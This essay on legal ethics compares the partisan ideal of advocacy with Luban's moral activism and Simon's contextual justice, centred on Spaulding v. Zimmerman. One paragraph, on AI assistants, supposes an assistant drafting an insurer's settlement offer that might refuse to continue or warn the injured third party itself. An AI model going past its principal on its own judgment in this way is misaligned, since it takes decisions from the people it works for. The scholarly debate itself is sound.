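# Moral activism and contextual justice as alternatives to partisan advocacy, for lawyers and AI assistants

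## What the partisan ideal asks of an advocate

The partisan ideal is the view that a lawyer should pursue a client's lawful aims zealously, without judging them morally. Philosophers call it the standard conception of the lawyer's role, and the American legal scholar William Simon calls it the Dominant View. Simon and the philosopher David Luban have each developed a full alternative. Luban argues for moral activism, in which lawyers are morally responsible for what they do for clients. When a client pursues a serious wrong, they should therefore argue with the client, limit their help, or refuse or stop representing the client. Simon argues for contextual justice, in which lawyers should do whatever seems most likely to promote justice in the circumstances. By justice he means legal merit, which is what the law supports in a case when read in light of its purposes and principles, rather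 than what a party can get away with.

The ideal belongs to the adversary system, the American way of settling disputes in court. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (Freedman, 1998) describes a system in which two sides put rival accounts of the facts and the law before a neutral decision-maker, who mostly listens and then rules. An American judge does not normally look for evidence. Each side's lawyer has to find it or request it from the other side under the rules of discovery, which let a party demand certain documents and testimony before trial. If a lawyer forgets to request something, usually nobody else will.

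Boon, in a review for Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, divides the ideal into partisanship, neutrality and non-accountability. Partisanship means doing everything the law allows to get the client what the client wants, regardless of the harm to the other side. Edmundson (1990), in *Lawyers' Justice*, gives Luban's example of a lawyer who gets a wealthy man out of a $5,000 debt to an old friend and former employee by pleading that the time limit for suing has passed. Neutrality means that lawyers do not let their moral opinion of a client's aim decide whether or how well they serve it. Another of Luban's examples, a lawyer who helps a man convicted of incest regain custody of his children, illustrates this.

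Non-accountability is freedom from moral blame for what an advocate does in the role. *Professional Secrecy and Its Exceptions* (Cramton and Knowles, 1998) describes two New York lawyers whose client had told them where he had hidden the bodies of two women he had killed. The lawyers found the bodies, then kept silent when a grieving parent asked them for information. There was a public outcry, but under the partisan ideal the lawyers did nothing blameworthy.

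Writers often conflate neutrality with non-accountability, and Luban's definition has only two principles, partisanship and non-accountability. But neutrality and non-accountability are worth distinguishing, because neutrality governs what the lawyer does, while non-accountability governs how others may fairly judge the lawyer afterwards. A lawyer could serve an odious client neutrally and still think herself partly to blame.

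In its most extreme form, the ideal covers advice and negotiation as well as trials. It is debatable how well it describes real lawyers. The legal scholar Ted Schneyer argues that it is one of several competing views of the lawyer's role, and that the profession's codes leave lawyers considerable discretion. Cramton and Knowles find his argument persuasive.

The partisan ideal has a clear appeal. Society has in effect promised that nobody will fail at a lawful aim because they lack legal knowledge, and the ideal's defenders, as Gillers (1986) describes them in *Can a Good Lawyer Be a Bad Person?*, hold that the lawyer keeps that promise. Where people disagree deeply about morals, clients can also be reassured that a lawyer need not share their values to represent them.

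### Spaulding v. Zimmerman

Teachers of legal ethics often test the partisan ideal on a lawsuit over a car accident in rural Minnesota. Luban also uses it as an example of a lawyer's role that conflicts with ordinary morality.

Late on 24 August 1956, cars driven by John Zimmerman, aged nineteen, and Florian Ledermann, aged fifteen, collided at a country crossing in Brandon that had no stop signs. The crash killed two people, one from each car, and seriously injured nine of the other ten. One of the injured was David Spaulding, aged twenty, who worked for the Zimmermans' road construction business. They were driving him home. He suffered a crushed chest, broken ribs and collarbones and a severe concussion, and his father sued on his behalf.

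Three doctors examined Spaulding for his own side. None noticed that his aorta, the main artery from the heart, had a dangerous bulge called an aneurysm. One wrote that the heart and aorta were normal. The defence then had a neurologist, Hewitt Hannah, examine him. On 26 February 1957 Hannah wrote to Zimmerman's lawyers that Spaulding had an aneurysm and that it might rupture, which would kill him. Hannah could not say for certain whether the accident had caused it. The Ledermanns' lawyer learned what was in the letter before negotiations began.

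On 5 March, the day after the court called the case for trial, the two sides settled Spaulding's claim for $6,500. The defence lawyers did not mention the aneurysm. They did not lie about it either, because nobody at the settlement talks went through the injuries one by one.

Spaulding's lawyer could have obtained Hannah's report by asking for it. Cramton and Knowles, who went through the court record and interviewed survivors, suggest several reasons why he didn't. He was just starting his career. He took the defence's silence to mean that Hannah had found nothing new. He also had a letter from one of Spaulding's doctors advising against any settlement for at least a year, and asking the other side for the report might have led to that letter being disclosed.

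Minnesota law at the time treated anyone under twenty-one as a minor, so a court had to approve the settlement. The petition listed only the injuries Spaulding's side knew about. The defence lawyers received a copy and again kept quiet. The judge approved the settlement on 8 May 1957, sixteen days before Spaulding's twenty-first birthday.

Early in 1959 Spaulding needed a medical check for the army reserve and went back to his family doctor, who found the aneurysm. The doctor then looked again at X-rays from shortly after the accident and saw that the aneurysm had already begun to form. A surgeon repaired the artery that March, but Spaulding suffered severe and permanent loss of speech, probably as a result of the treatment.

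Spaulding went back to court to have the settlement set aside, and he won, though on narrow grounds. The trial judge, Walter Rogosheske, could not find that both sides had made the same mistake, because the defence had known the truth. Nor could he find fraud, because the defence had made no false statement. He held that no rule obliged the defence to reveal what it knew while the parties were still bargaining, and he did not doubt its lawyers' good faith. But once the parties had agreed, he reasoned, they were petitioning the court together, and by letting the petition go through uncorrected the defence took "a calculated risk" that the settlement would stand. He also wrote that he believed he would have been justified in refusing to set the settlement aside if Spaulding had not been a minor, which would have left Spaulding with only whatever claim he had against his own doctor and lawyer.

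The Supreme Court of Minnesota affirmed that order in August 1962. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, Justice Thomas Gallagher (1962) wrote that "no canon of ethics or legal obligation may have required" the defence lawyers to tell Spaulding, his lawyer or even the court. But it was obvious to them that the settlement took no account of the aneurysm, and because Spaulding was a minor, that was enough to let a judge reopen the case. The court therefore set the settlement aside without finding that the defence lawyers had broken any duty. Cramton and Knowles read the decision as recognising a duty of candour to the court, owed only because Spaulding was a minor. The trial judge's memorandum supports that reading better than Gallagher's sentence does.

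Spaulding would have had no second chance if the timing had differed by sixteen days. After the appeal he obtained a larger settlement, though Cramton and Knowles could not establish the amount. They also conclude that the ethics rules of 1957 probably forbade the defence lawyers to warn him without their clients' consent, and that the rules in force in most states in 1998 would have led to the same result. The 1957 rules were not purely partisan, though, because they required a lawyer to obey his own conscience rather than the client's and allowed him to withdraw when a client insisted on an "unjust or immoral course".

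Under the partisan ideal, the defence lawyers did their job. Their opponent had failed to ask an obvious question, and they took the advantage the law allowed them. The ideal's supporters can add that the adversary system would not work if each side had to make up for the other's blunders, and that the remedy for a careless lawyer is a malpractice suit. This answer is coherent, but it means that a young man's life depended on whether his inexperienced lawyer sent a letter.

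The opinion doesn't mention that nobody told the defendants about the aneurysm. Surviving members of both families said that they had never known about it. The insurers had hired the defence lawyers and controlled their future business, and at least one insurer heard about Hannah's report, but Cramton and Knowles think that the lawyers most likely decided largely on their own not to disclose the aneurysm. They doubt that John Zimmerman would have kept silent, since his own brother had died in the crash and Spaulding was a co-worker and probably a friend. If they are right, the lawyers zealously pursued a wish that their client may never have had, which is a failure even by the standards of the partisan ideal. Floyd and Gallagher (2008), in *Legal Ethics, Narrative, and Professional Identity*, later retold the story from interviews, including one with Spaulding, who had not spoken about the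 events before.

### The rival models and the question for AI

In *The Ideology of Advocacy*, Simon (1978) criticised lawyers for guessing at a client's wishes and then fighting for the guess. He wrote that lawyers begin by assuming clients have certain basic ends, usually very selfish ones, and work to advance those. They assume that an injured person must want the largest possible award and that an accused person must want to escape all responsibility. Simon also criticised the broader set of arguments that lawyers used to defend partisanship. *Are Criminal Defenders Different?*, a later article in the Michigan Law Review, judged that he had shown even the most promising of these arguments to be self-contradictory. In 1978, Simon had not yet worked out an alternative to partisanship.

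In *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, Luban and Wendel date modern theoretical work on legal ethics to the 1970s and describe its first wave as a debate about conflicts between ordinary morality and the special morality of the lawyer's role. Luban joined that debate in 1983 with an essay called "The Adversary System Excuse", his name for the claim that advocates are not to blame for harm they do in their role, because the adversary system requires them to act that way. Luban thought the excuse was weak in most civil cases.

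Both alternatives date from 1988. Luban set out moral activism in his book *Lawyers and Justice*, and Simon argued in *Ethical Discretion in Lawyering* that the usual approaches to legal ethics were too categorical and that lawyers should use their own judgement in deciding whom to represent and how. In his view, lawyers should weigh the merits of a client's claims against those of opposing parties and of other people who might need a lawyer, and consider how far they could rely on the standard procedures to resolve the problem. Simon later expanded the argument into a book, *The Practice of Justice* (1998).

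Luban and Simon both oppose the partisan ideal, but Luban starts from what ordinary morality demands of a person who happens to be a lawyer, while Simon starts from the law itself. West (1999) notes in *The Zealous Advocacy of Justice in a Less Than Ideal Legal World* that Simon has a separate name, the "role morality" critique, for the school that measures lawyers against everyday moral duties.

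AI assistants now raise the same question outside the legal profession. People ask them to draft demands, negotiate prices and carry out long tasks, and some of that work disadvantages a third party. Suppose an insurer has an assistant sort the medical reports in an injury claim, including Hannah's letter, and draft a settlement offer. The assistant could draft the offer and say nothing, raise the aneurysm with the insurer, refuse to go on, or try to warn the injured man. A lawyer who keeps quiet can point to an opposing lawyer and a judge, whose jobs include catching what the lawyer leaves out. Much of an assistant's work has neither. A company that trains an assistant also makes this choice largely for everyone who uses it, while a lawyer makes it for one client at a time.

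## The adversary system excuse and the case against it

The adversary system excuse, which the defence lawyers in Spaulding v. Zimmerman could have offered for their silence, can be written out as a short argument:

1. The adversary system is a morally good way of settling disputes.
2. The system needs advocates who play the partisan role.
3. The role brings duties, such as keeping a client's secrets and pressing every lawful advantage.
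4. An advocate who does what those duties require is not to blame for the resulting harm.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has to accept that the Minnesota lawyers were blameless.

The excuse matters only when a lawyer does something that would otherwise be wrong. Ellmann (1990), in *Lawyering for Justice in a Flawed Democracy*, lists four kinds of conduct that Luban thinks ordinary morality prohibits: harming people without moral justification, deceiving them, manipulating a defensible law against its spirit, and pursuing unjust results. Ellmann doubts that lawyers need the excuse as often as Luban supposed. He cites Robert Nelson's survey of lawyers in large Chicago firms, in which only 16.2% had ever turned down a case on moral grounds. Of those who had not, 91.9% said nobody had ever asked them to take a case they found immoral.

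Luban thought these lawyers had set their own values aside at work and then adopted their clients' values. Ellmann offers the simpler explanation that most of them agreed with their clients, or at least saw some merit in the client's position. In *The Inevitability of Conscience* (2008), a reply to his critics, Luban also suspected that the overwhelming majority of cases raise no conflict between the lawyer's role and ordinary morality. So the argument is about a minority of cases, though lives are at stake in some of them.

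### Luban's four-step test

Luban accepts that a role can sometimes excuse an act that would otherwise be wrong. His four-step test, which Wasserman (1990) quotes in full in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, requires that the duty justify the act, the role justify the duty, the institution justify the role, and the institution's moral worth justify the institution.

Luban illustrates his argument with a logistics officer for a famine-relief charity. To reach one remote village, she needs trucks from a powerful local boss. She overhears him sending someone to kill a man that night, and he tells her that if the man escapes, she will not get the trucks. She keeps silent. Her silence gets the trucks, the trucks carry the food, and the food saves many innocent lives. Luban thinks that together these reasons outweigh what she owes the victim. He then imagines an anthropologist in the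 same village who must keep the same secret to protect a research project. The anthropologist can give the same chain of reasons, but a gain in anthropological knowledge is not worth a man's life.

A charity that saves thousands of lives can excuse a lot, and a research project much less, only because the charity does more good. The other steps in the argument connect the act to the institution's good without adding to it, so the excuse is only as strong as its weakest step.

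The adversary system excuse can also fail for a particular tactic, even if the system itself is excellent. In the Dalkon Shield litigation, over a faulty contraceptive device that sterilised thousands of women, defence lawyers asked the women detailed questions about their sex lives to make them drop their suits for fear of having to answer in open court. Luban points out that this tactic undercuts one of the best arguments for the adversary system, which is that it gets every side's case before an impartial fact-finder.

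In the Minnesota case, the lower steps are at least plausible. The lawyers kept silent because of their duty of confidentiality. That duty is part of the role of defence counsel, and the role is part of the system of civil litigation. But their silence left a twenty-year-old at risk of dying, so whether the excuse works depends on how much the civil adversary system is worth.

### Why Luban thinks the system is weakly justified

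Luban considers the usual defences of the adversary system and rejects nearly all of them. Norman Spaulding (2008), in *The Rule of Law in Action*, summarises Luban's reasons before arguing against them.

The best-known defence of the adversary system is that two motivated opponents will uncover the truth. Luban considers this unproven. He is happy for lawyers to argue opposing readings of the law as forcefully as they can, because their arguments are in the open and the judge can compare them. Facts are different because a lawyer can hide them, and a partisan lawyer often has a reason to.

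A second defence is that people's legal rights are safest when each person has a lawyer fighting for them. But a zealous lawyer tries to get whatever the court will give, including things the client has no right to, and getting those things infringes the other side's rights. Defenders reply that opposing lawyers, the judge and the jury keep such excesses in check. Luban answers that lawyers can manipulate those checks too. In the Minnesota case, the opposing lawyer who should have provided the check was a novice and never asked for the report.

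Other defences of the adversary system do not depend on its results. Some writers compare a lawyer's devotion to a client to friendship and consider it good in itself. Luban agrees that this devotion has moral value, but denies that it justifies harming other people. The philosopher Alan Donagan appealed to human dignity, arguing that a court treats people as having nothing worth hearing if it refuses to hear their good-faith accounts of a dispute. Luban accepts this too, but replies that adversary lawyers go far beyond presenting good-faith accounts. He also argues, as Edmundson notes, that an inquisitorial system, in which the judge leads the investigation, could give people a hearing.

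Luban also rejects appeals to consent and tradition. He argues that Americans never agreed to the adversary system, and that it is a minor part of their tradition and could be changed without disaster.

That leaves what Luban calls the pragmatic justification, which holds that people should keep an institution if it does a necessary job reasonably well and replacing it would do more harm than good. Luban thought the adversary system met this standard. He compared it with West Germany's inquisitorial system, which did not strike him as manifestly unjust. But adopting that system would have meant giving up jury trials, weakening the ideal of a day in court and trusting a large judicial bureaucracy.

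Luban wrote that this pragmatic justification is "about as weak as it could be and still be a ...". In civil cases it could therefore excuse only the most minor departures from ordinary morality. It is an argument against replacing the adversary system, and a defence lawyer who warned David Spaulding would have left judges, juries and the day in court in place.

### The exception for criminal defence

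Luban judges the system by its civil side because he thinks criminal defence has a different purpose. In an ordinary civil suit, two fairly evenly matched parties want a court to decide who owes what. In a criminal case, one side is the state, and the defence lawyer's main job is to protect the accused from it, "even at the expense of justice". He therefore lets criminal defence lawyers be about as zealous as they already are. He excuses the New York lawyers who kept quiet about the bodies of their client's victims, because confidentiality is part of an adequate defence, which helps to restrain the state.

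But Luban recognised that states are not the only powerful institutions. He extended the exception to relatively weak clients facing powerful organisations, public or private, so that their lawyers "can fight dirtier than their adversaries' lawyers can fight back".

Suppose a poor tenant owes six months' rent to a company that owns thousands of flats. She has no real defence, but the company served its court papers incorrectly. Spaulding notes that courts throw out suits for this even when the defendant knew about them. On Luban's view, the tenant's lawyer may use the mistake, but the company's lawyer may not use a similar technicality against her.

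The comparison with criminal defence holds up well on the severity of the harm, since losing a home can be worse than a short jail sentence. Luban himself wrote that he would rather spend thirty days in jail than pay a $20,000 fine. But a landlord cannot prosecute or imprison anyone, and fear of state tyranny was the original reason for the exception.

Ellmann's more damaging objection is that if the company's lawyers obey Luban's rules, the extra freedom given to the tenant's lawyer helps her only in cases she deserves to lose. The rules forbid the company's lawyers to pursue unjust results, so they should concede every case she deserves to win. If they break the rules, Ellmann would readily let her lawyer break them too, as self-defence. Self-defence seems a better basis for the tenant's privilege than the size of her landlord, and it would depend on what the other side was actually doing.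 Ellmann also doubts that any two lawyers would agree on who counts as powerless.

Edmundson objects to making an exception only for criminal defence. Luban justifies criminal defence directly, with political reasons drawn from liberalism, rather than through the four-step test, and Edmundson sees no reason why civil advocacy should not be justified the same way. Civil suits also serve a political purpose, because they keep the peace, and losers accept the result more easily if somebody fought hard for them. The presence of a victim doesn't distinguish civil cases from criminal ones, since most crimes have victims too.

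Edmundson then argues that the lawyers' silence about the aneurysm in the Minnesota case would be no less troubling if the driver had been on trial for drunk driving. The silence would be somewhat more forgivable, he argues, if the driver in the civil case had been blameless, uninsured and about to lose everything he owned. Our reactions seem to depend on how much the client stands to lose, and the opponent's power matters much less than Luban's scheme implies.

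Luban restricted the exception in one kind of criminal case. In 1988 he held that a lawyer defending a man accused of rape should not use cross-examination to attack the complainant's sexual reputation, even if she had in fact consented, because women also need protection from oppressive power. Ellmann objected that an innocent man could go to prison because his own lawyer had weighed his defence against a political goal. Luban partly conceded the point in 2008, in response to a similar criticism from the legal scholar Katherine Kruse. If the accused had honestly believed that the woman consented, Luban now found the argument for presenting the man's story compelling. He added that in two decades he had never met a lawyer who agreed with his earlier view.

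### Is the system worth more than Luban allows?

Ellmann accepts most of what Luban says about the adversary system but denies that it makes the system's justification weak. If the system protects rights as well as any other, it may be as good as people can currently devise. Some of the harm in replacing it would also be moral, since Luban's own list of what Americans would lose includes the jury and the day in court.

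Ellmann's other objection is that if lawyers stopped doing the things Luban condemns, the legal system might become much worse at finding facts and protecting rights. Luban's argument works if the result is today's system without its immoral side effects. Nobody can rule out the worse outcome, because the alternative does not exist yet, and Luban admitted that his own vision of law practice was "vague and idealistic".

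This is a good reply to a proposal to abolish partisanship, but a weaker one to a proposal to limit it. Luban's fallback position was that lawyers could give up some practices without endangering the system, just as it had survived the introduction of discovery. Ellmann concedes that some of what lawyers now do may be unnecessary. According to Zipursky (2010), Daniel Markovits, a later theorist of legal ethics, goes further and thinks that an adversary system would produce more justice if lawyers could abandon their advocacy when they were about to subvert it. If so, the system does not need the full partisan role, and the excuse's second premise fails however good the system is.

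Spaulding argues that Luban judges the adversary system by the wrong goals, because the system sacrifices truth and the protection of rights to party control too often for either to be its primary goal. Party control means that the parties decide what to look for, what to argue and when to settle. Spaulding values party control and juries because they spread the power to make law among ordinary citizens. The framers of the Constitution protected the jury because they distrusted judges, and jurors bring passion and perception to a case as well as reason. Spaulding thinks no choice of watch is neutral in front of a jury, and he knows a respected trial lawyer who swaps an expensive watch for a Timex so that jurors will not assume his client is rich.

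Luban replied that if jurors acquit a rapist because they find his lawyer lovable, the verdict has nothing to do with justice or with the man's dignity. Spaulding fairly objected that Luban had again assumed the defendant's guilt. His democratic argument does identify a positive value beyond the pragmatic justification, but it does little to defend the lawyers in Minnesota. No jury heard David Spaulding's claim, and he could hardly control his own case while the other side was hiding the most important fact in it.

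### Can the system's worth excuse a single act?

Wasserman thinks that Luban is too generous to lawyers, even in criminal defence. The charity officer's silence brings food to the village. But if the New York lawyers had quietly told the police where the bodies were, criminal defence would have carried on much as before, because it depends on a general practice of keeping clients' secrets, which one breach barely affects. So if the good that an institution does is the excuse for an act, lawyers will rarely have that excuse, because a single act rarely makes a difference to the institution.

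The objection exposes a gap in the four-step test that Luban's later position partly fills. In *Freedom and Constraint in Legal Ethics* (1990), which made "mid-course corrections" to his book, Luban defended treating professional duties as presumptions that a strong enough moral reason can defeat. In 2008 he justified the presumption on the grounds that people rely on those who hold themselves out as lawyers to follow the profession's rules. A client who has told a lawyer a secret, for example, has relied on that lawyer, whether or not one disclosure would weaken the system.

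The presumption also reduces how much lawyers must deliberate in routine cases. Luban had joked that his test would make lawyers agonize all night over every minor landlord-tenant case. He answered that they could read the theory in a book like his and then apply it in a few moments. Ellmann found this unconvincing and suggested that lawyers should normally rely on their role and reopen the moral question only in exceptional cases. The presumption comes close to Ellmann's suggestion because only serious reasons can defeat it.

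Spaulding argued that Luban was inconsistent about how serious the moral reasons for breaking a professional duty must be. Luban sometimes said the system could excuse only slight wrongs, and at other times said that only a serious moral obligation could override a professional duty. If even modest wrongs count against the lawyer, Spaulding argued, lawyers would betray clients so often that clients would stop trusting them with important decisions. If only grave wrongs count, Luban is hardly proposing a change, because lawyers can already turn away clients they find repugnant. Luban replied that the two statements are consistent because the system excuses slight wrongs but not serious ones. He left it to the lawyer to tell them apart and offered no formula, since he thinks moral reflection does not work by formulas. His reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but in the many cases between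 slight and serious, a client still cannot know in advance what the lawyer will do.

Lawyers may also lack the facts they would need to make a moral judgment. Spaulding's example is Chiquita, the banana company, which paid about $1.7 million over seven years to a right-wing paramilitary group in Colombia to protect its workers. The United States designated the group a terrorist organisation in 2001. Roderick Hills, a corporate lawyer who joined the board in 2002, objected when he discovered the truth and advised the company to tell the Justice Department. The payments were illegal, but Spaulding doubts that anyone could have known whether stopping them was morally right, because stopping might have got workers killed and continuing helped fund a violent group.

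Luban's reply deals mainly with doubts about moral principles. He says ordinary morality may be unclear in hard cases, but it is no longer unclear to a lawyer who has decided that a tactic is wrong. This works for the Dalkon Shield questions, where the facts were plain, but it doesn't much help someone in Hills's position. The excuse doesn't fit Chiquita well either, because even the partisan ideal covers only a client's lawful aims, and these payments were illegal.

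Bradley Wendel objected to the test's starting point. By Luban's account, Wendel argued that Luban should start with the purposes of the legal system and derive the lawyer's ethics from them, rather than start with an individual bound by ordinary morality and ask what the role can excuse. Legal ethics would then be a "freestanding normative domain", and lawyers would not have to justify each act by ordinary moral standards. Simon (2015) later described a central theme of Wendel's work as the view that concerns for justice must give way to the needs of social order.

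Luban answered with an analogy from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum. A batter who hits a home run through a neighbour's window still has to pay for the window, even though the rules of baseball are complete and do not mention property damage. The players could escape the debt only by playing a different game, which Applbaum calls acidball, with an extra rule that dissolves all their outside obligations. No such game exists, and Luban thinks becoming a lawyer does not dissolve outside obligations either.

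The analogy shows that a role cannot cancel outside duties merely by having its own rules. But courts exist to settle disputes such as who pays for the window, which the rules of baseball have no authority to decide. Wendel can therefore still argue that the law has an authority over lawyers that no game has over its players.

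## Moral activism as a way of practising law

A morally activist lawyer does what morality would require of her if she could not appeal to the adversary system excuse. In *Lawyers and Justice*, Luban wrote that, trivial lapses aside, anything that would be wrong for a non-lawyer to do on someone else's behalf is also wrong for a lawyer. In 2008 he wrote, more cautiously, that a lawyer's moral obligations will often differ very little from those of a non-lawyer in similar circumstances, though it may be hard to work out what the non-lawyer should do.

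Ellmann points out that Luban still requires lawyers to be partisan wherever common morality allows it, so a moral activist with an honest client and a fair claim should fight as hard as any other lawyer. Luban also keeps his exceptions for criminal defence and for weak clients facing powerful organisations. The model therefore mainly restrains lawyers who represent the stronger side, or one of two equal sides, in civil suits.

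### From argument to disclosure

A lawyer's mildest response to a client's wrongful plan is to argue against it, which requires only a sincere belief that the plan is wrong. Luban wants the lawyer to try to influence the client for the better rather than simply withdraw. He expects the client to influence the lawyer too, and perhaps change her mind.

Luban cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments as evidence that dissent can work. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what seemed to be severe electric shocks, and about 63% obeyed. The figure rose to 90% when Milgram paired volunteers with someone who obeyed without complaint, and fell to 10% when the partner challenged the experimenter and refused. Luban suspects that executives who approve an ugly tactic have often followed one another's lead, and that a lawyer who objects may lead them to reconsider. But Milgram's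 dissenters refused to take part as well as objecting, so the result supports refusal at least as much as argument. The volunteers also didn't have millions of dollars at stake.

If the client insists, the lawyer can stay on the case but refuse to use the tactic. This makes sense when the tactic is wrong but the case is not, and when the wrong is serious enough to overcome the presumption that the lawyer should follow her professional duties. A lawyer for the maker of the Dalkon Shield could have contested the medical evidence but refused to question the women who sued about their sex lives.

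When the client's aim is unjust, dropping one tactic won't help, and the lawyer should decline the case or withdraw from it. Declining is easier to justify, because the client has not yet relied on her and American lawyers have no legal duty to accept any particular client. Withdrawing can harm a client who has relied on her, so she needs a stronger reason and should first try to change the client's mind. Professional rules also limit when and how she may withdraw.

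In the gravest cases Luban accepts, with slight reluctance, what he calls betrayal, most clearly when a lawyer discloses a client's secret. He holds that in ordinary civil cases a lawyer should not keep a confidence if doing so would "work an injustice" or substantially damage an innocent party. By that standard, the lawyers in Minnesota should have told David Spaulding about his aneurysm. But "work an injustice" covers far more than threats to life. Read literally, it would require a lawyer to reveal any secret that, if kept, would win the client an undeserved verdict. Civil clients would then have little confidentiality when they most want it.

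Luban says that when a professional rule forbids what morality requires, the lawyer must engage in civil disobedience and may have to risk punishment. Ellmann objects that if the rules conflict with morality as often as Luban believes, lawyers would be breaking them all the time. Lawyers may also have promised to obey the rules. New York's application form asked would-be lawyers whether they would try to follow the professional code, and Ellmann doubts that anyone who answered no would soon be sworn in. Such a promise is a reason to put up with smaller wrongs, though it does not bind a lawyer to do something terrible.

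It is less clear how sure the lawyer must be. Luban says she should doubt herself while deciding, but not let those doubts weaken her action afterwards. He compares her to a civil jury, which must award full damages even if the evidence only slightly favours the plaintiff. The comparison fits arguing with a client or refusing to help better than it fits disclosing a secret. Courts require much stronger proof to imprison someone than to award money. Similarly, a lawyer should presumably be surer before revealing a secret, which she can never take back, than before starting an awkward conversation.

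### Luban's cases

*Lawyers and Justice* opens with an eighteenth-century case, *Annesley v. Anglesey*. A man who had usurped an estate hired a lawyer to prosecute the rightful owner, James Annesley, for murder, to get him out of the way. If the lawyer believed Annesley innocent, he was trying to have a man killed for money. A non-lawyer could not excuse this by saying the courts would sort it out, so a morally activist lawyer would have refused the case.

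Luban's more ordinary cases are harder. One is the wealthy man who relied on a time limit to avoid repaying his old friend. Luban thinks the man's lawyer should not have used that defence. Edmundson is not convinced that the man still had a moral duty to pay. As years go by, debtors come to rely on not being asked for the money, and expectations change. Where morality is unclear, he argues, the law often helps to settle what people owe each other. If he is right, a lawyer can't always work out what morality requires without first considering the law.

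Luban also criticises lawyers for immigrants held in a detention centre, who challenged the centre for lacking the required environmental impact statement. He apparently thought the detainees deserved to win, but disliked their lawyers using an environmental law merely as a tool. Ellmann replies that the law is a tool, and that Congress may well have expected people to enforce environmental rules for their own reasons. Luban's criticism also fits poorly with his exception for the powerless, which seems to cover detainees fighting the government.

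A moral activist can represent a bad client. Luban's "lawyer for a principle" does so to defend something worth defending. His example is the American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who argued that Nazis had a right to march in Skokie, Illinois, a predominantly Jewish town. Luban relies on the doctrine of double effect, which allows an act with bad side effects if its direct effect is acceptable and the person intends only that effect. The lawyer intends to protect free speech, and the march is a side effect.

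Edmundson worries that the same doctrine would excuse the lawyer who prosecuted Annesley, since he could claim he meant only to protect his client's property. The worry seems mistaken, because the prosecution would have protected the property only by getting rid of Annesley, so his conviction was the means and not a side effect. Ellmann raises a harder case, a lawyer who takes bad clients because she believes that representing everyone leads to just decisions overall. She too is acting on a principle, and she accepts responsibility for it. If Luban approves of her, he has to accept again most of what he rejected with the adversary system excuse. To avoid this, he would have to say that free speech is worth the harm in Skokie, but that the general benefits of civil advocacy are usually too weak to justify serious harm to someone else.

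The name of Luban's other figure, the "lawyer for the damned", alludes to "The Devil and Daniel Webster", Stephen Vincent Benét's story about a farmer who sells his soul and gets the advocate Webster to argue him out of the bargain. This lawyer wants both to save a guilty client from the consequences of her actions and "to transform and redeem her". Ellmann doubts that lawyers are fit for the job. Luban himself says that they are no more virtuous or compassionate than other people, though he thinks their training helps them see how institutions affect human lives.

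### Changing the rules and serving people without power

The professional codes of the 1980s already permitted much of this. Lawyers could decline cases, raise moral concerns and often withdraw. One of the two main American codes even said it was often desirable to point out factors that might lead a client to a morally just decision.

Luban wanted the codes to go further and let lawyers refuse to use immoral tactics or pursue unjust aims without withdrawing, even if the client insisted. He also thought the codes divided control the wrong way round. They generally let lawyers overrule clients on tactics, but required lawyers to accept the client's lawful aims or withdraw. Luban would let the client choose among morally acceptable legal arguments, out of respect for the client's dignity, and let the lawyer insist on moral limits to both aims and methods.

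Edmundson finds both changes hard to put into practice. A lawyer who tells a client "I won't do that" is either threatening to leave, which the codes already allowed, or announcing that she will act for the client against his instructions. Acting against his instructions would seem presumptuous unless she could point to a law or binding rule. As for tactics, Luban quotes a corporate lawyer who described his work as picking fly droppings out of pepper. Each decision to hand over or hold back a document is arguably tactical, and few clients would want to make thousands of these decisions.

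Luban never settled whether the new rules should be binding or only aspirational. He thought they could at least teach lawyers something and give them backing when clients pressed them to misbehave. Ellmann worries that if only some lawyers obeyed, clients of the others would gain an advantage. This is a strong argument against a vague binding rule, but a weaker one against a rule that only protects lawyers who refuse, because such a rule punishes nobody for reaching a different moral judgment.

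In the second half of *Lawyers and Justice*, which is about politics, Luban argues that the principles that make American government legitimate imply a right to at least minimal legal help in civil cases as well as criminal ones. To provide it, he would let non-lawyers handle routine legal work and make every lawyer do some unpaid work for people who can't afford a lawyer. Edmundson thought the defence of compulsory unpaid work was the most powerful part of the book, but Ellmann and Wasserman were not persuaded that lawyers owe it. Together, the proposals in the book's two halves would restrain lawyers for the powerful in civil cases and give the powerless more lawyers, who would face fewer restraints.

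Luban calls a lawyer who works for law reform on behalf of the poor a "people's lawyer". She prefers class actions, which seek a ruling for a whole group, to helping clients one at a time, and she also lobbies and organises communities. Luban accepts that she may sometimes manipulate the people she works with, as comrades in a political struggle do, and may put the interests of future generations ahead of those of living clients. A tenant who wants her heating repaired this winter might reasonably object to becoming a test case. Ellmann defends people's lawyers against many of their critics but thinks that Luban gives them too much power over their clients.

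### How often lawyers refuse

The best-known figures come from Nelson's survey of large Chicago firms, published in 1985. In it, 16.2% of lawyers had turned down a case on moral grounds. The figures imply that at most about 7% more had been asked to take a case they found immoral and had not refused. So no more than about 23% had been asked to take such a case, and at least seven in ten of those had refused one. Lawyers often refused cases they recognised as immoral, but most had never been offered one they saw that way.

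Over three-quarters of Nelson's lawyers said it was appropriate to act as a client's conscience when the opportunity arose. But most of the advice they gave concerned business, investments or narrow legal problems. Ellmann notes, however, that Nelson's data did not focus on how often advice touched on morality. When the lawyers were asked for ideas for legal reform, only 12.3% offered any that they said would hurt some of their own clients. Nelson thought that large social questions rarely came up in this kind of work, and that legal training could lead lawyers to treat a question of values as one of technique.

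Three decades later, Vaughan and Oakley (2016), in *'Gorilla exceptions' and the ethically apathetic corporate lawyer*, interviewed 57 corporate finance lawyers at global firms in the City of London and found little sign of moral activism. The lawyers took deals at face value, saw themselves as technicians carrying out the client's wishes and did not "push" ethics. One renewable energy lawyer said they did not quiz clients about human rights abuses in supply chains and that, for all they knew, the solar panels came from child labour. Many trusted their firms to take only respectable clients. They had personal "redlines", things they would not do for a client, but Vaughan and Oakley considered these somewhat hypocritical. Interviews like these can't show how common such attitudes are, but they suggest why so few of Nelson's lawyers remembered an immoral case, since lawyers who take a deal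 at face value are unlikely to discover anything they would have to refuse.

Younger lawyers may want more freedom to turn down work. In a survey by the legal services company Obelisk, reported by Legal Futures, nearly two-thirds of young lawyers said employers should let them refuse some work for ethical reasons, but only 18% said theirs did. Just over half felt able to challenge management about something they considered unethical. These opinions are weak evidence of how many would actually refuse.

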